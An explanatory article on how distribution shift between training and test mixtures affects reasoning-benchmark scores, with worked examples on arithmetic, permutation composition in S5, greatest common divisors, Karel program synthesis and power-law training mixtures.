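# Distribution shift between training and test data in reasoning benchmarks

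## Training data, test data and what a score is taken to show

Distribution shift is a difference between the examples a machine-learning model learns from and the examples people later test or use it on. It especially affects reasoning benchmarks, which are fixed collections of problems in arithmetic, logic, programming and similar subjects. Researchers compare models by the share of problems each one solves. Readers usually take a high score to mean that a model has learned a general skill, and a low score to mean that it has not or cannot. Either conclusion can be wrong because of how the problems were sampled alone, even when the answer key is correct.

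### What a held-out test measures

The models in question are neural networks, which are large formulas with adjustable numbers. A training program tunes these numbers until the outputs match the correct answers on a collection of examples, the training set. A big enough network can do this by memorising the answers, so researchers score it on a second collection, the test set, which they keep out of training. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace this practice to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, needed a way to tell whether the AI projects it funded were making progress.

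Researchers usually assume that the training and test problems come from one distribution, meaning a rule that gives every possible problem a probability of appearing. Randomly splitting a single set of problems, say 80% for training and 20% for testing, makes this assumption true by construction. The test score then estimates the model's accuracy on new problems from that distribution. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for this estimate to be justified: the test problems were not used in making the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. With 1,000 problems and a true accuracy of 70%, the score will usually be within three percentage points of the true accuracy.

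*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a held-out score as a guarantee about aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. Because the guarantee is only about the aggregate, a model can fail completely on a rare kind of problem and still score well. The guarantee also does not cover problems from a different distribution. D'Amour and colleagues repeatedly trained networks for image recognition, medical imaging, language tasks and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores but behaved differently on other kinds of input.

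*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) gives a very plain example of distribution shift. (OOD stands for "out of distribution" and means unlike the training data.) Shintani trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, written in the form 49+07=056. The model got 92% of them exactly right. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra leading zero, as 049+007=0056, it got only 0.08% right. The extra zeros did not change the value of any number, carry or answer. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the 92% score that the model can add numbers below 100.

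NIST (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Adding questions to a test narrows the gap between the two, but it doesn't show whether that universe is the one a reader has in mind. The word "generalise" is also ambiguous. The blogger shash42 points out in *Does "generalization" generalize?* that statisticians use it for new samples from the same distribution, while people who discuss language models use it to mean many other things.

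### A score as a weighted average

Some notation makes the problem easier to see. Call one reusable part of a task a skill, and let s stand for a combination of skills that a problem requires. Let q(s) be the share of test problems that require s, and a(s) the model's accuracy on those problems. The overall score is

A(q) = Σₛ q(s) · a(s)

where the sum runs over all combinations. The list of shares q is the test mixture, and whoever designs the test chooses it. The accuracies a(s) are a product of training, and so of the training mixture: the probabilities with which skills, lengths and difficulty levels enter the training examples. A score can therefore move for two unrelated reasons. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Power Law*, keep the test mixture uniform and change only the training mixture, so any difference in their scores must come from a. Somebody who rebalances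 a test and runs the same model again changes only q. When two published scores differ in both model and test, the totals alone cannot tell a reader which of the two moved.

In the formula, s must record everything that affects accuracy. If s records only that a problem is a sum of two numbers below 100, then Shintani's two tests have the same q, and a(s) fell sharply between them without any retraining. If s also records the layout, a(s) is the same on both tests and the whole drop in score comes from the change in q.

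### Shifts in weighting and shifts in support

Suppose a model gets every addition problem right and half of all multiplication problems. Its training examples were 90% addition and 10% multiplication, but the test is split evenly between the two. This is a weighting shift, in which the training and test mixtures cover the same examples with different frequencies.

- On the training mixture: 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95
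- On the test mixture: 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

The support of a mixture is the set of examples it produces with probability above zero. In a support shift, the test contains examples outside the support of the training mixture. Suppose the test now has equal parts addition, multiplication and subtraction, but the training data had no minus signs, and the model gets every subtraction wrong.

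- On the training mixture: 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95
- On the test mixture: ⅓ × 1.0 + ⅓ × 0.5 + ⅓ × 0 = 0.50

Support shifts can be less obvious than an operation missing from the training data. A test may use a familiar part in a role it never had in training, such as "multiply by 7" as the last step when it had only been the first.

A score is inflated relative to a claim when it is higher than the model's ability on the range of problems the claim covers. A score of 0.95 is accurate for the training mixture, but it is inflated when someone uses it as evidence that the model can handle all three operations.

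- Equal parts of the three operations, as claimed: 0.50
- The test actually given, without subtraction: 0.95, which is 0.45 too high

The opposite error is hidden generalisation, where the model has an ability, or could learn it, but the chosen training mixture or test fails to show it. A test can hide the ability if most of its problems are far beyond the model's reach. The training mixture can hide it too. For example, one network design could be trained from scratch on two mixtures, P and P′, and then tested on the same even mix of two problem types.

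- After training on P: 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.02
- After training on P′: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.90

A researcher who trained networks only on P might well report that such networks cannot learn the task. No improvement to the test would reveal the mistake, because the model trained on P does fail. Someone would have to train the same kind of network on different data to discover it.

### The standard term: covariate shift

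Statisticians have an older name for most of this, covariate shift. A *covariate* is an input feature, and covariate shift means that the frequencies of the inputs change while the correct answer to each input stays the same. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits the idea to Shimodaira and writes it as p_tr(y|x) = p_te(y|x) but p_tr(x) ≠ p_te(x), where x is the input, y is the answer, and the subscripts mark training and test. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat". Similarly, 15 × 7 is 105 in any data set, so both weighting shift and support shift in arithmetic are kinds of covariate shift.

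The distinction still matters because the training data carries some information about every kind of problem in the test under a weighting shift, but not under a support shift. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that training data determines the relation between inputs and answers only for inputs within its own support. If every number in training is 50 or less, a rule that multiplies correctly up to 50 and returns zero for larger numbers fits the data perfectly, as does ordinary multiplication. Which rule the network learns depends on its design and on chance variation in training.

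Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, similarly split a fall in performance into three parts. The first comes from a higher share of hard examples of kinds already in the training data, the second from a changed relation between inputs and answers, and the third from examples that were rare or absent in training. For arithmetic, the second part is zero. Reweighting the existing data may deal with the hard but familiar examples, while unfamiliar ones call for new data. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the line between familiar and unfamiliar examples is partly arbitrary, and finite data blurs it further. A skill that appears with a probability of one in a million is within the support of the training distribution, but a training set of 100,000 examples has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it.

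### Arithmetic and permutations

Much of the cleanest evidence comes from two families of tasks, one of which is multi-step arithmetic. Wang and colleagues ask a model for the value of expressions such as 23 + 15 × 7 − 42 × 3, with whole numbers from 1 to 50. Multiplication comes first, so this is 23 + 105 − 126 = 2. They count an operation together with its number as one skill, so "+15" and "×7" are two skills. These labels follow the expression as written, but the 7 still multiplies only the 15. A model that worked strictly from left to right would get 672.

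The other family comes from the branch of algebra called group theory. A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed number of objects. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, write a permutation of five objects as five digits, each giving the place to which the object in that position moves. So 42315 sends the first object to fourth place and the fourth to first, and leaves the others alone. Composition means carrying out one permutation after another. Here is 42315 followed by 12534, applied to the letters A to E:

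- At the start: A B C D E
- After 42315, which swaps the first and fourth: D B C A E
- After 12534, which sends third to fifth, fourth to third and fifth to fourth: D B A E C

A has ended in third place, B in second, C in fifth, D in first and E in fourth, so the two steps together equal the single permutation 32514. Order matters: 12534 followed by 42315 gives 42531. (Some authors, among them Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, write products from right to left, which is a trap for anyone comparing papers.)

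The identity, 12345, leaves every object in place. Every permutation has an inverse that undoes it. The inverse of 12534 is 12453, while 42315 is its own inverse because it only swaps two objects. Five objects have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 permutations, which form the group S5 under composition.

Composing permutations is a form of state tracking, the task of giving the final state after a sequence of changes. Many other tracking problems, such as evaluating true-or-false expressions, reduce to composing permutations of five or more objects, which follows from a 1986 result by Barrington that Li and colleagues cite. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, the model receives four permutations and must give their product. If all four are uniformly random, knowing any three of them leaves all 120 answers equally likely. In arithmetic, by contrast, a rough idea of the numbers gives at least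 a rough idea of the size of the answer.

Researchers like these tasks because they can specify the data completely. Four permutations from S5 give 120⁴ (about 207 million) possible problems, and the experimenter knows the exact probability of each in the training and test data. Shintani can state that two-digit addition already contains all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, so a later failure on three-digit numbers cannot come from a missing digit rule. The experimenter can also introduce one shift at a time, as Shintani did with the leading zero. Nobody can do this with a commercial language model, because its training data is mostly unknown.

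Enumerable tasks also make it easier to find out whether models with equal scores use different methods. Li and colleagues trained language models on sequences of 100 permutations and found that each model settled on one of two internal methods. Runs that differed only in the order of the training data sometimes produced different methods. One method composes neighbouring permutations in growing blocks. The other first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, then works out the rest of the answer. Models using either method would have scored full marks on a test of short sequences. Both kinds gave correct answers only up to some length, usually close to the training length, but models using the block method generally stayed accurate on longer sequences.

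### Direct and step-by-step models

How widely many of the results apply also depends on whether the model answers directly or step by step. A direct model learns to give only the final answer, so for 23 + 15 × 7 − 42 × 3 it must produce 2 at once. A step-by-step model learns to write out intermediate results first, here 105, 126 and 128, and can refer back to them as it works out the next.

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters, then tested them on sequences that had not occurred in training. When the functions were six random one-to-one substitution tables, models that answered directly scored exactly 0% at every sequence length from two to six, while models that worked step by step were nearly perfect. Direct models sometimes did well with other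 functions, such as sorting letters or picking out vowels, so the 0% score does not hold for them in general. On the substitution data, however, the claim that transformers cannot combine known functions in new ways would be true only of the direct models.

Wang and colleagues use direct models throughout their arithmetic and S5 experiments. Li and colleagues use an intermediate setup in which the training program checks the predicted state after every permutation, but the model computes each state from the permutations alone, without reading its earlier answers.

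## How the mix of test questions changes a model's score

A hypothetical model receives four permutations from S5 and must give their product. It has mastered the 24 permutations that are most frequent in some collection of problems. It answers correctly when all four are among those 24 and wrongly when any of them is among the other 96. The calculation below changes only the test, not the model.

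### One model, two scores

Suppose a test draws each of the four permutations independently from a power law with exponent 1.5. The permutation that ranks k-th in frequency then has a probability proportional to 1/k^1.5, so the second is about a third as likely as the first, and the 100th is a thousand times less likely. (Wang and colleagues use power laws for training data, which is a different experiment.) The score follows from adding up these terms:

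- Sum of 1/k^1.5 over the 24 most frequent permutations: 2.208
- Sum over all 120: 2.430
- Share of the probability on the 24: 2.208 / 2.430 = 0.909
- Chance that all four are among the 24: 0.909⁴ ≈ 0.68

The model scores about 68%. On a uniform test, where all 120 permutations are equally likely, the 24 have only a fifth of the probability:

- Share of the probability on the 24: 24 / 120 = 0.2
- Chance that all four are among the 24: 0.2⁴ = 0.0016

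The score is now 0.16%. Sorting the questions by how many of their permutations the model has mastered makes the reason plain.

| Mastered permutations in the question | Share of power-law test | Share of uniform test | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68.2% | 0.16% | 100% |
| 3 | 27.4% | 2.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 15.4% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.28% | 41.0% | 0% |
| 0 | 0.007% | 41.0% | 0% |

Both scores are correct. The model fails on more than 99% of the possible questions, but a reader who saw only the 68% would probably think it can compose permutations and makes occasional mistakes.

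Much of the gap comes from the length of the questions. If each question involved a single permutation, the model would score 91% on one test and 20% on the other, a ratio of about 4.5. With four permutations, that ratio is raised to the fourth power, or about 430. A seemingly tolerable skew in the frequency of single skills can therefore become very large across whole questions. The assumption that the model is always wrong outside its 24 permutations matters much less. If it guessed at random among the 120 possible answers instead, its scores would be 68.4% and 1.0%.

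### Reweighting the results of a test

Somebody who has only the power-law results might hope to work out the uniform score from them without giving a new test. Statisticians have a standard method for this, called importance weighting. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, describes it as sampling from one distribution and then correcting for the distortion. With q(s) for the test mixture, as before, and u(s) for the mixture of interest, each result gets the weight

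w(s) = u(s) / q(s)

and the estimated score is the average of w(s) · c over all questions, where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The addition and multiplication example from the previous section can serve as a check. The model got every addition right and half of the multiplications, and 90% of the questions were additions. With 1,000 questions, the estimate for an even mix is:

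- Weight of an addition: 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.556
- Weight of a multiplication: 0.5 / 0.1 = 5
- Estimated score: (900 × 0.556 + 50 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.75

This figure is correct, but the method cannot handle a support shift. If the mixture of interest includes subtraction and the test had none, q(s) is zero for subtraction, and there are no results to reweight.

Even with full support, unequal weights waste data. In the example, the 100 multiplications now determine half of the estimate, so any luck in that small group counts for more. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of questions from the mixture of interest that would give an equally precise estimate. Owen gives the formula

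nₑ = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

For the 1,000 arithmetic questions it comes to 360, a loss that most people could live with.

For the S5 test the loss is far worse. The rarest permutation has a probability of 0.031% under the power law, against 0.83% under uniform sampling, so it is about 27 times rarer and gets a weight of about 27. The commonest gets a weight of 0.02. Weights multiply across the four positions. A question made of four copies of the rarest permutation would count as much as 500,000 ordinary questions, and it would turn up about once in 100 trillion. The effective sample size of 100,000 power-law questions is again a calculation:

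- Mean squared weight for one permutation: 10.76
- Mean squared weight for four: 10.76⁴ ≈ 13,400
- Effective sample size: 100,000 / 13,400 ≈ 7.5

So 100,000 questions give an estimate about as precise as 7 uniformly drawn ones would. Owen reports a similar problem in a simulation of how long a software project takes. To estimate the probability of a very long delay, he lengthened all the task times so that delays became common. His 10,000 simulated projects had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one of them carried 43% of the total weight.

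Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) point out in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the loss of precision depends on the quantity being estimated, which the usual formula leaves out. The same weighted sample can estimate one quantity well and another very badly. The model with 24 permutations is a lucky case because all its right answers fall on common permutations with modest weights. Weighting would give a score of 0.16% with a standard error of only about 0.01 percentage points. But to trust that figure, the tester would have to be confident that the model also fails on rare combinations that the test hardly contains.

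Suppose a model correctly handles only the 100 most frequent permutations. Its uniform score is (100/120)⁴, or 48%. The weighted estimate from 100,000 power-law questions would have a standard error of about 15 points, or 18 in the common variant that divides by the sum of the weights. That is too imprecise to be useful in exactly the case where someone would want the estimate, when a model may handle some of the rarer permutations. For S5, generating 1,000 uniform questions and running the model again is much simpler. Reweighting matters more when the test is fixed and new questions are hard to write.

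### Greatest common divisors

In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) tested the same models on two mixes of questions, which gave very different impressions of them. He trained small transformers to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers, which is the largest number that divides both. For example, the GCD of 8 and 12 is 4.

Charton scored every model on two test sets of 100,000 pairs each. For the natural test set, he drew both numbers uniformly between 1 and 1,000,000. For the stratified test set, he first chose the answer k uniformly between 1 and 100, then picked two numbers up to 1,000,000/k with no common factor and multiplied both by k. This gave about 1,000 pairs for each value of k.

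The natural test set is heavily skewed towards small answers. Two random numbers are both multiples of k with probability 1/k². For k to be their greatest common divisor, they must also have no common factor left after division by k, and the probability of that is 6/π², or about 0.608. Together these give the law

P(GCD = k) = 6 / (π²k²)

About 60.8% of natural pairs have a GCD of 1, 15.2% have a GCD of 2, and 6.8% have a GCD of 3. Only about six pairs in the whole test set have a GCD of 100.

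Charton also varied the base in which he wrote the numbers. Base 10 uses ten different digits, and base 997 uses 997 of them. The scores for some of the bases, with training pairs drawn uniformly like the natural test set, were:

| Base | Natural test set | Divisors right, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 997 | 61.3% | 1 |
| 15 | 71.7% | 9 |
| 2 | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 84.7% | 13 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 27 |
| 420 | 96.8% | 38 |

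The bases rank differently in the two columns. Base 2 gets fewer divisors right than base 15 but scores ten points higher on the natural test set, because the divisors it gets right include 2, which is the answer to 15% of natural pairs.

Charton found that a model gives the same answer for nearly all pairs with the same GCD. In base 10, it gets 13 GCDs up to 100 right: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. These are the products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25. For other pairs, the model nearly always gives the largest number on this list that divides the true GCD. For example, it answers 5 when the GCD is 15, 10 when it is 30, and 1 when it is 7.

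The list depends on the base the numbers are written in. In base 10, a number's final digits show whether it is divisible by 2, 5 or products of the two, but not whether it is divisible by 3 or 7. In base 2, a model can count the zeros at the end of each number. It correctly finds that 8 (1000) and 12 (1100) have a GCD of 4, but for 7 (111) and 14 (1110) it answers 1 instead of 7. Because 997 is prime, final digits in base 997 don't show divisibility by any number from 2 to 100, so the model answers 1 almost every time. That is correct for 60.8% of natural pairs. Charton attributes the slightly higher measured accuracy, 61.3%, to sampling error.

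The learned rule also explains the base-10 score. Adding up 6/(π²k²) over the 13 divisors gives 84.3%, close to the measured 84.7%. (An appendix to the paper gives a theoretical value of 88.6%, which does not agree with this sum.) The model is nearly always right when the correct answer is one of these 13 divisors, and it never gives any of the other 87 answers. Its natural score is high because most natural pairs have one of the 13 as their answer, so the score is not evidence of a general method that works 85% of the time.

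Larger models did not help. In base 30, Charton got 93.3% on the natural test set with fewer than 300,000 parameters and 93.4% with 714 million. In base 31, models of every size scored about 61%. These results alone might suggest that transformers cannot learn the task.

Reweighting would have worked better here than for S5. By the same formula, 100,000 natural pairs have an effective sample size of about 1,800 for an even mix of the 100 divisors. The natural test set is very uneven, but only in its mix of divisors, whereas the S5 weights multiply over four positions.

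### What other training mixtures did

When Charton changed the training mixture but kept both test sets the same, the same kind of network learned far more. Under uniform sampling, 90% of the operands (the two numbers in each pair) are above 100,000, so the training data almost never includes a simple pair such as 6 and 9. He first switched to log-uniform operands, which make one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones. Both numbers were below 100 in 11% of the new training pairs. This change does not affect how often each greatest common divisor (GCD) occurs.

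In base 10, the number of divisors the model got right rose from 13 to 48. In base 997 it rose from 1 to 64, and the best result for any base was 73. Charton suggests that the models memorise easy cases and that this helps them with hard ones. Results improved on both test sets even though the training data now looked less like the test data.

Next he also changed the distribution of outcomes, making the probability of a GCD of k proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k². Small divisors are still more common in this log-uniform mixture, but by much less. With both changes, the best models got 91 of 100 divisors right.

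| Training mixture | Base 10: natural score | Base 10: divisors right | Base 1000: natural score | Base 1000: divisors right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform operands | 84.7% | 13 | 84.7% | 14 (22 after longer training) |
| Log-uniform operands | 97.6% | 48 | 99.1% | 71 |
| Log-uniform operands and outcomes | 94.3% | 65 | 97.9% | 91 |

The last step greatly improved the models' scores on the stratified test set but slightly lowered them on the natural test set. In base 2, it severely hurt performance on both test sets. The model failed to learn the answer 1, and its score on the natural test set fell from 94.4% to 16.5%.

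Charton also tried making every GCD from 1 to 100 equally common in training, with uniform operands. In base 10, the natural score then became unstable. It was 81% after one round of training, 6% after the next and 4% after the one after that, while the number of divisors the model got right stayed at about 14.

The model still sorted pairs into the same groups as before. It could not tell pairs with a GCD of 1 from those with 3, 7, 9 or 11, so it gave them all the same answer. When small divisors are more common in training, the best single answer for this group is 1. When all divisors are equally common, no answer in the group is a better guess than any other, and the model's choice changed from 1 to 19 to 73. Each time it chose 1, the natural score rose by 61 points. The score swung by 77 points even though the model's ability to tell pairs apart had barely changed.

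Training on fully uniform outcomes worked better in some bases. In base 1000, the model eventually got 95 divisors right, and models in some larger bases got 99. But the base-1000 model was weak on the smallest divisors. It was right on only 43% of pairs with a GCD of 1, 74% of those with 2 and 85% of those with 3. Pairs with a GCD of k make up 6/(π²k²) of the natural distribution, so these errors limit the model's score on it to about 60%, compared with 61.3% for the base-997 model that answers 1 for every pair.

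Other arithmetic tasks give mixed support for rebalancing. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) uses Charton's method of sampling operands for problems of the form aᵇ mod c, the remainder after dividing aᵇ by c. With uniform sampling, large remainders are rare and the models may never learn to produce them. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) tests rebalancing on a task based on the Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers and triples odd numbers before adding 1. Inputs that need long calculations are naturally rare in this task. Making them more common left accuracy unchanged at best, and in some number bases the models stopped learning almost entirely. Charton's gains are therefore strong evidence about greatest common divisors, but they do not establish that a flatter training mixture is generally better.

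### A test set from the training generator

The problem is older than these studies. *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis* (Shin, Kant and colleagues, 2019) examined models that write a short program from examples of what it should do. Researchers in this field usually used the same random generator to produce both training and test problems. The programs were in Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid with walls and markers. The model was given five pairs of grids, each showing the grid before and after the program ran, and had to write a program that worked on all five and on a sixth pair it was not given.

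Shin and colleagues retrained a published model and got 73.52% on its original test set. They then kept the test programs but replaced the grids with new ones, with sizes, walls and markers spread as evenly as possible. Accuracy fell to 27.9%. On narrower sets, where most cells held large piles of markers, it was close to zero. The programs were no harder, so the drop came from the examples used to specify them.

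The simplest programs contain only actions, such as "move" or "turn left", with no loops or conditions. The model got 99.24% of these right in the original test set. When Shin and colleagues made new action-only programs, it got 16% of those with one action right and 73% of those with eight, even though longer programs should be harder. Every program in the original data had at least two actions and at least one "move", so the training data contained no single-action programs. The original test set had none either, so testing on it could not have revealed the failure.

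Retraining on evenly spread grids mostly fixed the problem with the grids. On one set with many markers, accuracy rose from 0.04% to 69%. Adding short programs to the training data raised accuracy on single actions only from 16% to 20%. Shin and colleagues also tried a calculator task, which asks for the last digit of expressions such as 5+4*(2+3). Evening out one feature of the training expressions at a time, such as their length, raised accuracy by about three to five percentage points on average.

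Shin and colleagues also collected 36 Karel exercises that people had written for students. The original model solved 4, and the model trained on evenly spread grids solved 7. Many of the exercises came with fewer than five examples, and after both models were trained to handle this, the original solved 12 and the evenly trained one 11. The researchers noted that the exercise grids resembled the original training data in the features they had evened out. Training on evenly spread grids therefore brought no clear benefit on exercises written by people, although 36 exercises are too few to detect a small one.

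### Choosing a mixture

A test that samples questions at their natural frequencies is right for estimating how a model will perform in expected use. If a program will receive pairs of random numbers up to a million, Charton's base-10 model will give the correct answer about 85% of the time. Its failure on pairs with a GCD of 97 hardly matters, since only six or seven in every 100,000 pairs have that GCD. A balanced test would be misleading here, because it would give those pairs as much weight as pairs with no common factor. The base-1000 model with 95 divisors right would look excellent on such a test even though it gets more than half of the most common kind of question wrong.

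*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) applies the same reasoning to choosing a language model. It labels the questions in 54 benchmarks by subject and skill, so that users can assemble a test for a particular purpose. When 15 models were compared for use as a legal chatbot, the model that scored highest on legal reasoning questions was not the one that scored highest on a general test.

The program that generates a benchmark's questions often determines how common each type is, and this mix may bear little relation to what users ask. The Karel model scored 73.5% on problems from its own generator but solved only 4 of 36 exercises (11%) written for students. A claim about how well a model will perform in use therefore needs evidence about what users will ask.

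Testing whether a model has mastered a task requires a balanced test set. Answering 1 every time scores about 61% on Charton's natural test set and 1% on the stratified one, but it doesn't show any ability to find a greatest common divisor. Similarly, the claim that a model can compose permutations in S5 covers all 120 permutations, so the 0.16% score is much better evidence about it than the 68% score.

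Balancing a test set is not entirely neutral, because someone has to decide what to balance. Charton's natural test set is uniform over pairs of numbers but uneven over their answers, which matters if the skill being tested is recognising each divisor. Testing a claim that a model can handle numbers of any size would instead require balancing the operands by size.

In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue for weighting all difficulty levels equally, but only when nothing is known about the test's intended use. Suppose one model beats another by 10 points on average across the range of difficulty, but nobody knows where its advantage lies. A test that gives extra weight to hard questions gives less to easier ones, where the whole advantage might lie. Only a uniform test is sure to show the full 10 points. This argument takes the difficulty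 scale as given. Sun and colleagues estimate difficulty from which models solve which questions, and stretching part of that scale would change which set of questions counts as uniform.

By this standard, 10 of the 25 popular benchmarks they analysed are far from uniform, meaning their questions would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty scale to be spread evenly across it. They also prove that if the gap between two models changes by at most one point for each hundredth of the scale, a mismatch of a tenth of the scale can distort the measured gap by at most 10 points.

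The mixture can have a fairly small effect on scores in ordinary benchmarks. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compares 15 language models on English questions under four different mixtures of subjects. On average, a model's score varied by 3.4 points between mixtures, and no model's varied by more than 5. That is enough to reorder models with similar scores, but far smaller than the gap between 68% and 0.16%. Changing the mixture can't move a score by more than the model's accuracy differs between the kinds of question whose shares change. The imaginary S5 model is always right on one kind and always wrong on the rest, whereas the language models' accuracy varied much less between subjects.

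## When uneven training data helps a model learn

Wang and colleagues kept the test uniform across skills and changed only how often each skill appeared in training. Models that saw some skills far more often than others did better on the test than models trained on uniform data, which is the usual choice because it matches the test and leaves no skill especially rare. In S5, the model learned the task only with the uneven mixture.

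### Two training mixtures and one uniform test

For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters from scratch, so it started with no knowledge of numbers. Each expression had four operations. One training mixture drew numbers uniformly from 1 to 50, so each number made up 2% of the draws. The other drew the same numbers using a power law with exponent 1.0, so the most common number made up 22% of the draws and the rarest 0.4%. The researchers ranked the numbers in random order because otherwise small numbers would have been the most common, which would also have made the uneven mixture easier.

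Each model was trained for 10,000 steps on about 10 million expressions, then tested on 100,000 uniformly sampled ones. Averaged over four random seeds, the models trained on power-law data got about 82% right and those trained on uniform data got about 64%, even though the uniform data had the same distribution as the test set. Since the training budget was fixed, this is a difference in learning speed, and the uniform models might have kept improving with more steps.

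When the training data followed a power law with exponent 1.5 over randomly ranked permutations in S5, a small four-layer transformer learned to compose four permutations almost perfectly on uniformly sampled test questions. The same network failed to learn the task when trained on uniform data.

Memorising could not have produced the good score. Training used 51.2 million sequences (200,000 steps of 256 new sequences each), and S5 has about 207 million possible questions, so at least three-quarters of them never appeared in training. The uniform run covered about 22% of the possible questions, which was more than the power-law run covered, because the power-law run kept repeating common combinations.

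Wang and colleagues found that models also learned faster from power-law data than from uniform data in two tasks written in English, even though the test data was uniform. The first task consists of questions about made-up people, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Alice?", with three or four relations in a chain. The second consists of synthetic school mathematics problems with two to eight operations.

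### How rare the rarest permutation is

A power law could in principle starve the rarest skills so badly that they hardly appear. With 51.2 million sequences this does not happen:

- Probability of the rarest permutation in one position: 0.0313%
- Chance that it appears somewhere in a sequence of four: 0.125%
- Sequences that contain it: 0.00125 × 51.2 million ≈ 64,000

It appears about 16,000 times in each of the four positions, and even twice in a row about 15 times. The difference between the training and test mixtures is therefore a weighting shift and not a support shift. (A question made of four copies of the rarest permutation would almost certainly never turn up in a training run of this length, so the model still has to generalise to whole questions.)

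Uniform training would include the same rare permutation in about 1.7 million sequences, 26 times as many. The model trained that way still failed, so a shortage of examples cannot be the reason.

### Why uniform sampling can stall learning

To find out why, Wang and colleagues simplified the task enough to analyse it mathematically. Each of d skills has a hidden sign, +1 or −1. Each question lists k skills, and the answer is the product of their signs. If skills A, B, C and D have the signs −1, +1, −1 and −1, the answer to the question "A, B, C, D" is −1. The learner starts with a small random number as its estimate of each sign and answers a question by multiplying its estimates for the listed skills.

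Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each estimate slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A learner can work out the sign of D from a question only if it already knows the product of the other three signs. At the start the estimates are random, so some questions push the estimate for D up and others push it down. When all skills are equally common, D appears with many different skills and the pushes nearly cancel. When skill frequencies follow a power law, D appears mostly with the same few skills, and the pushes are mostly in the same direction. That direction can be wrong, but then the learner ends up with every sign reversed, and the reversals cancel out in a product of an even number of signs.

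Averaged over the training data, one step changes the estimate wⱼ of skill j by

Δwⱼ = η k pⱼ (Aᵏ⁻¹ wⱼ* − Bᵏ⁻¹ wⱼ)

where wⱼ* is the true sign, pⱼ is the frequency of the skill in training and η is the step size. A = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢwᵢ* measures how well the estimates agree with the true signs, and common skills count for more in it. B = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ² measures how large the estimates are. The first term pulls the estimate towards the true sign, and the second shrinks it towards zero.

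At the start, A typically has a size of about r√(Σᵢ pᵢ²), where r is the typical size of the first random estimates. The formula raises A to the power k − 1, so a small A gives a very small pull. For 120 skills, four skills per question and r = 0.1, the starting values work out as follows:

| | Uniform | Power law, exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of A | 0.009 | 0.045 |
| A³ | 0.00000076 | 0.000092 |
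| Pull on the commonest skill (4pA³) | 0.000000025 | 0.00015 |
| Pull on the rarest skill (4pA³) | 0.000000025 | 0.00000011 |

Under the power law, the pull on the most common skill is about 6,000 times stronger. Even the rarest skill gets a pull about 4.5 times stronger, although it appears 27 times less often, because the larger A more than makes up for the drop in frequency.

The estimates for the common skills (the "head" of the distribution) are therefore the first to approach their true values. This raises A, which is the same for every skill, so learning also speeds up for the rare skills in the "tail". Once the estimates for the five most common skills are right, A is about 0.72 even if all the others are still near zero. The pull on the rarest skill is then about 4,000 times its starting value. The rare skills improve slowly at the end, when all the skills are partly learned, because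 few examples contain them.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same stages in S5. They divided the 120 permutations into five groups by frequency, and the model first learned questions made of permutations from the most common group. They measured the gradient, which is the slope that training follows, on questions with one permutation from the rarest group. After the model had begun to solve questions made only of common permutations, this gradient was much larger when the other three permutations were common than when they came from the middle groups. This matches the prediction from the simplified task, although a large gradient is only indirect evidence of learning.

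### What the theorems prove

Wang and colleagues prove two theorems about the hidden signs. One gives a lower bound for uniform training when the learner uses correlational queries, meaning that it learns about the data only through averages of the answer multiplied by some function of the question, each known up to a small error. Gradient descent on squared error is one such learner. To get below a certain fixed error, these learners need on the order of d^(k/2) examples, unless they make an enormous number of queries. Converting the permitted error in each average into a number of examples relies on a standard rule of thumb.

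The other theorem gives an upper bound on the number of examples needed with power-law training. It assumes an exponent α above 1, a fixed even k, small random starting values, a small enough step size and large enough batches. It also assumes that the learner already has the right form, a product of one estimate per skill. Under these conditions, gradient descent recovers either all the correct signs or all of them reversed from on the order of d^(2α) examples, times factors that depend on k and the required precision.

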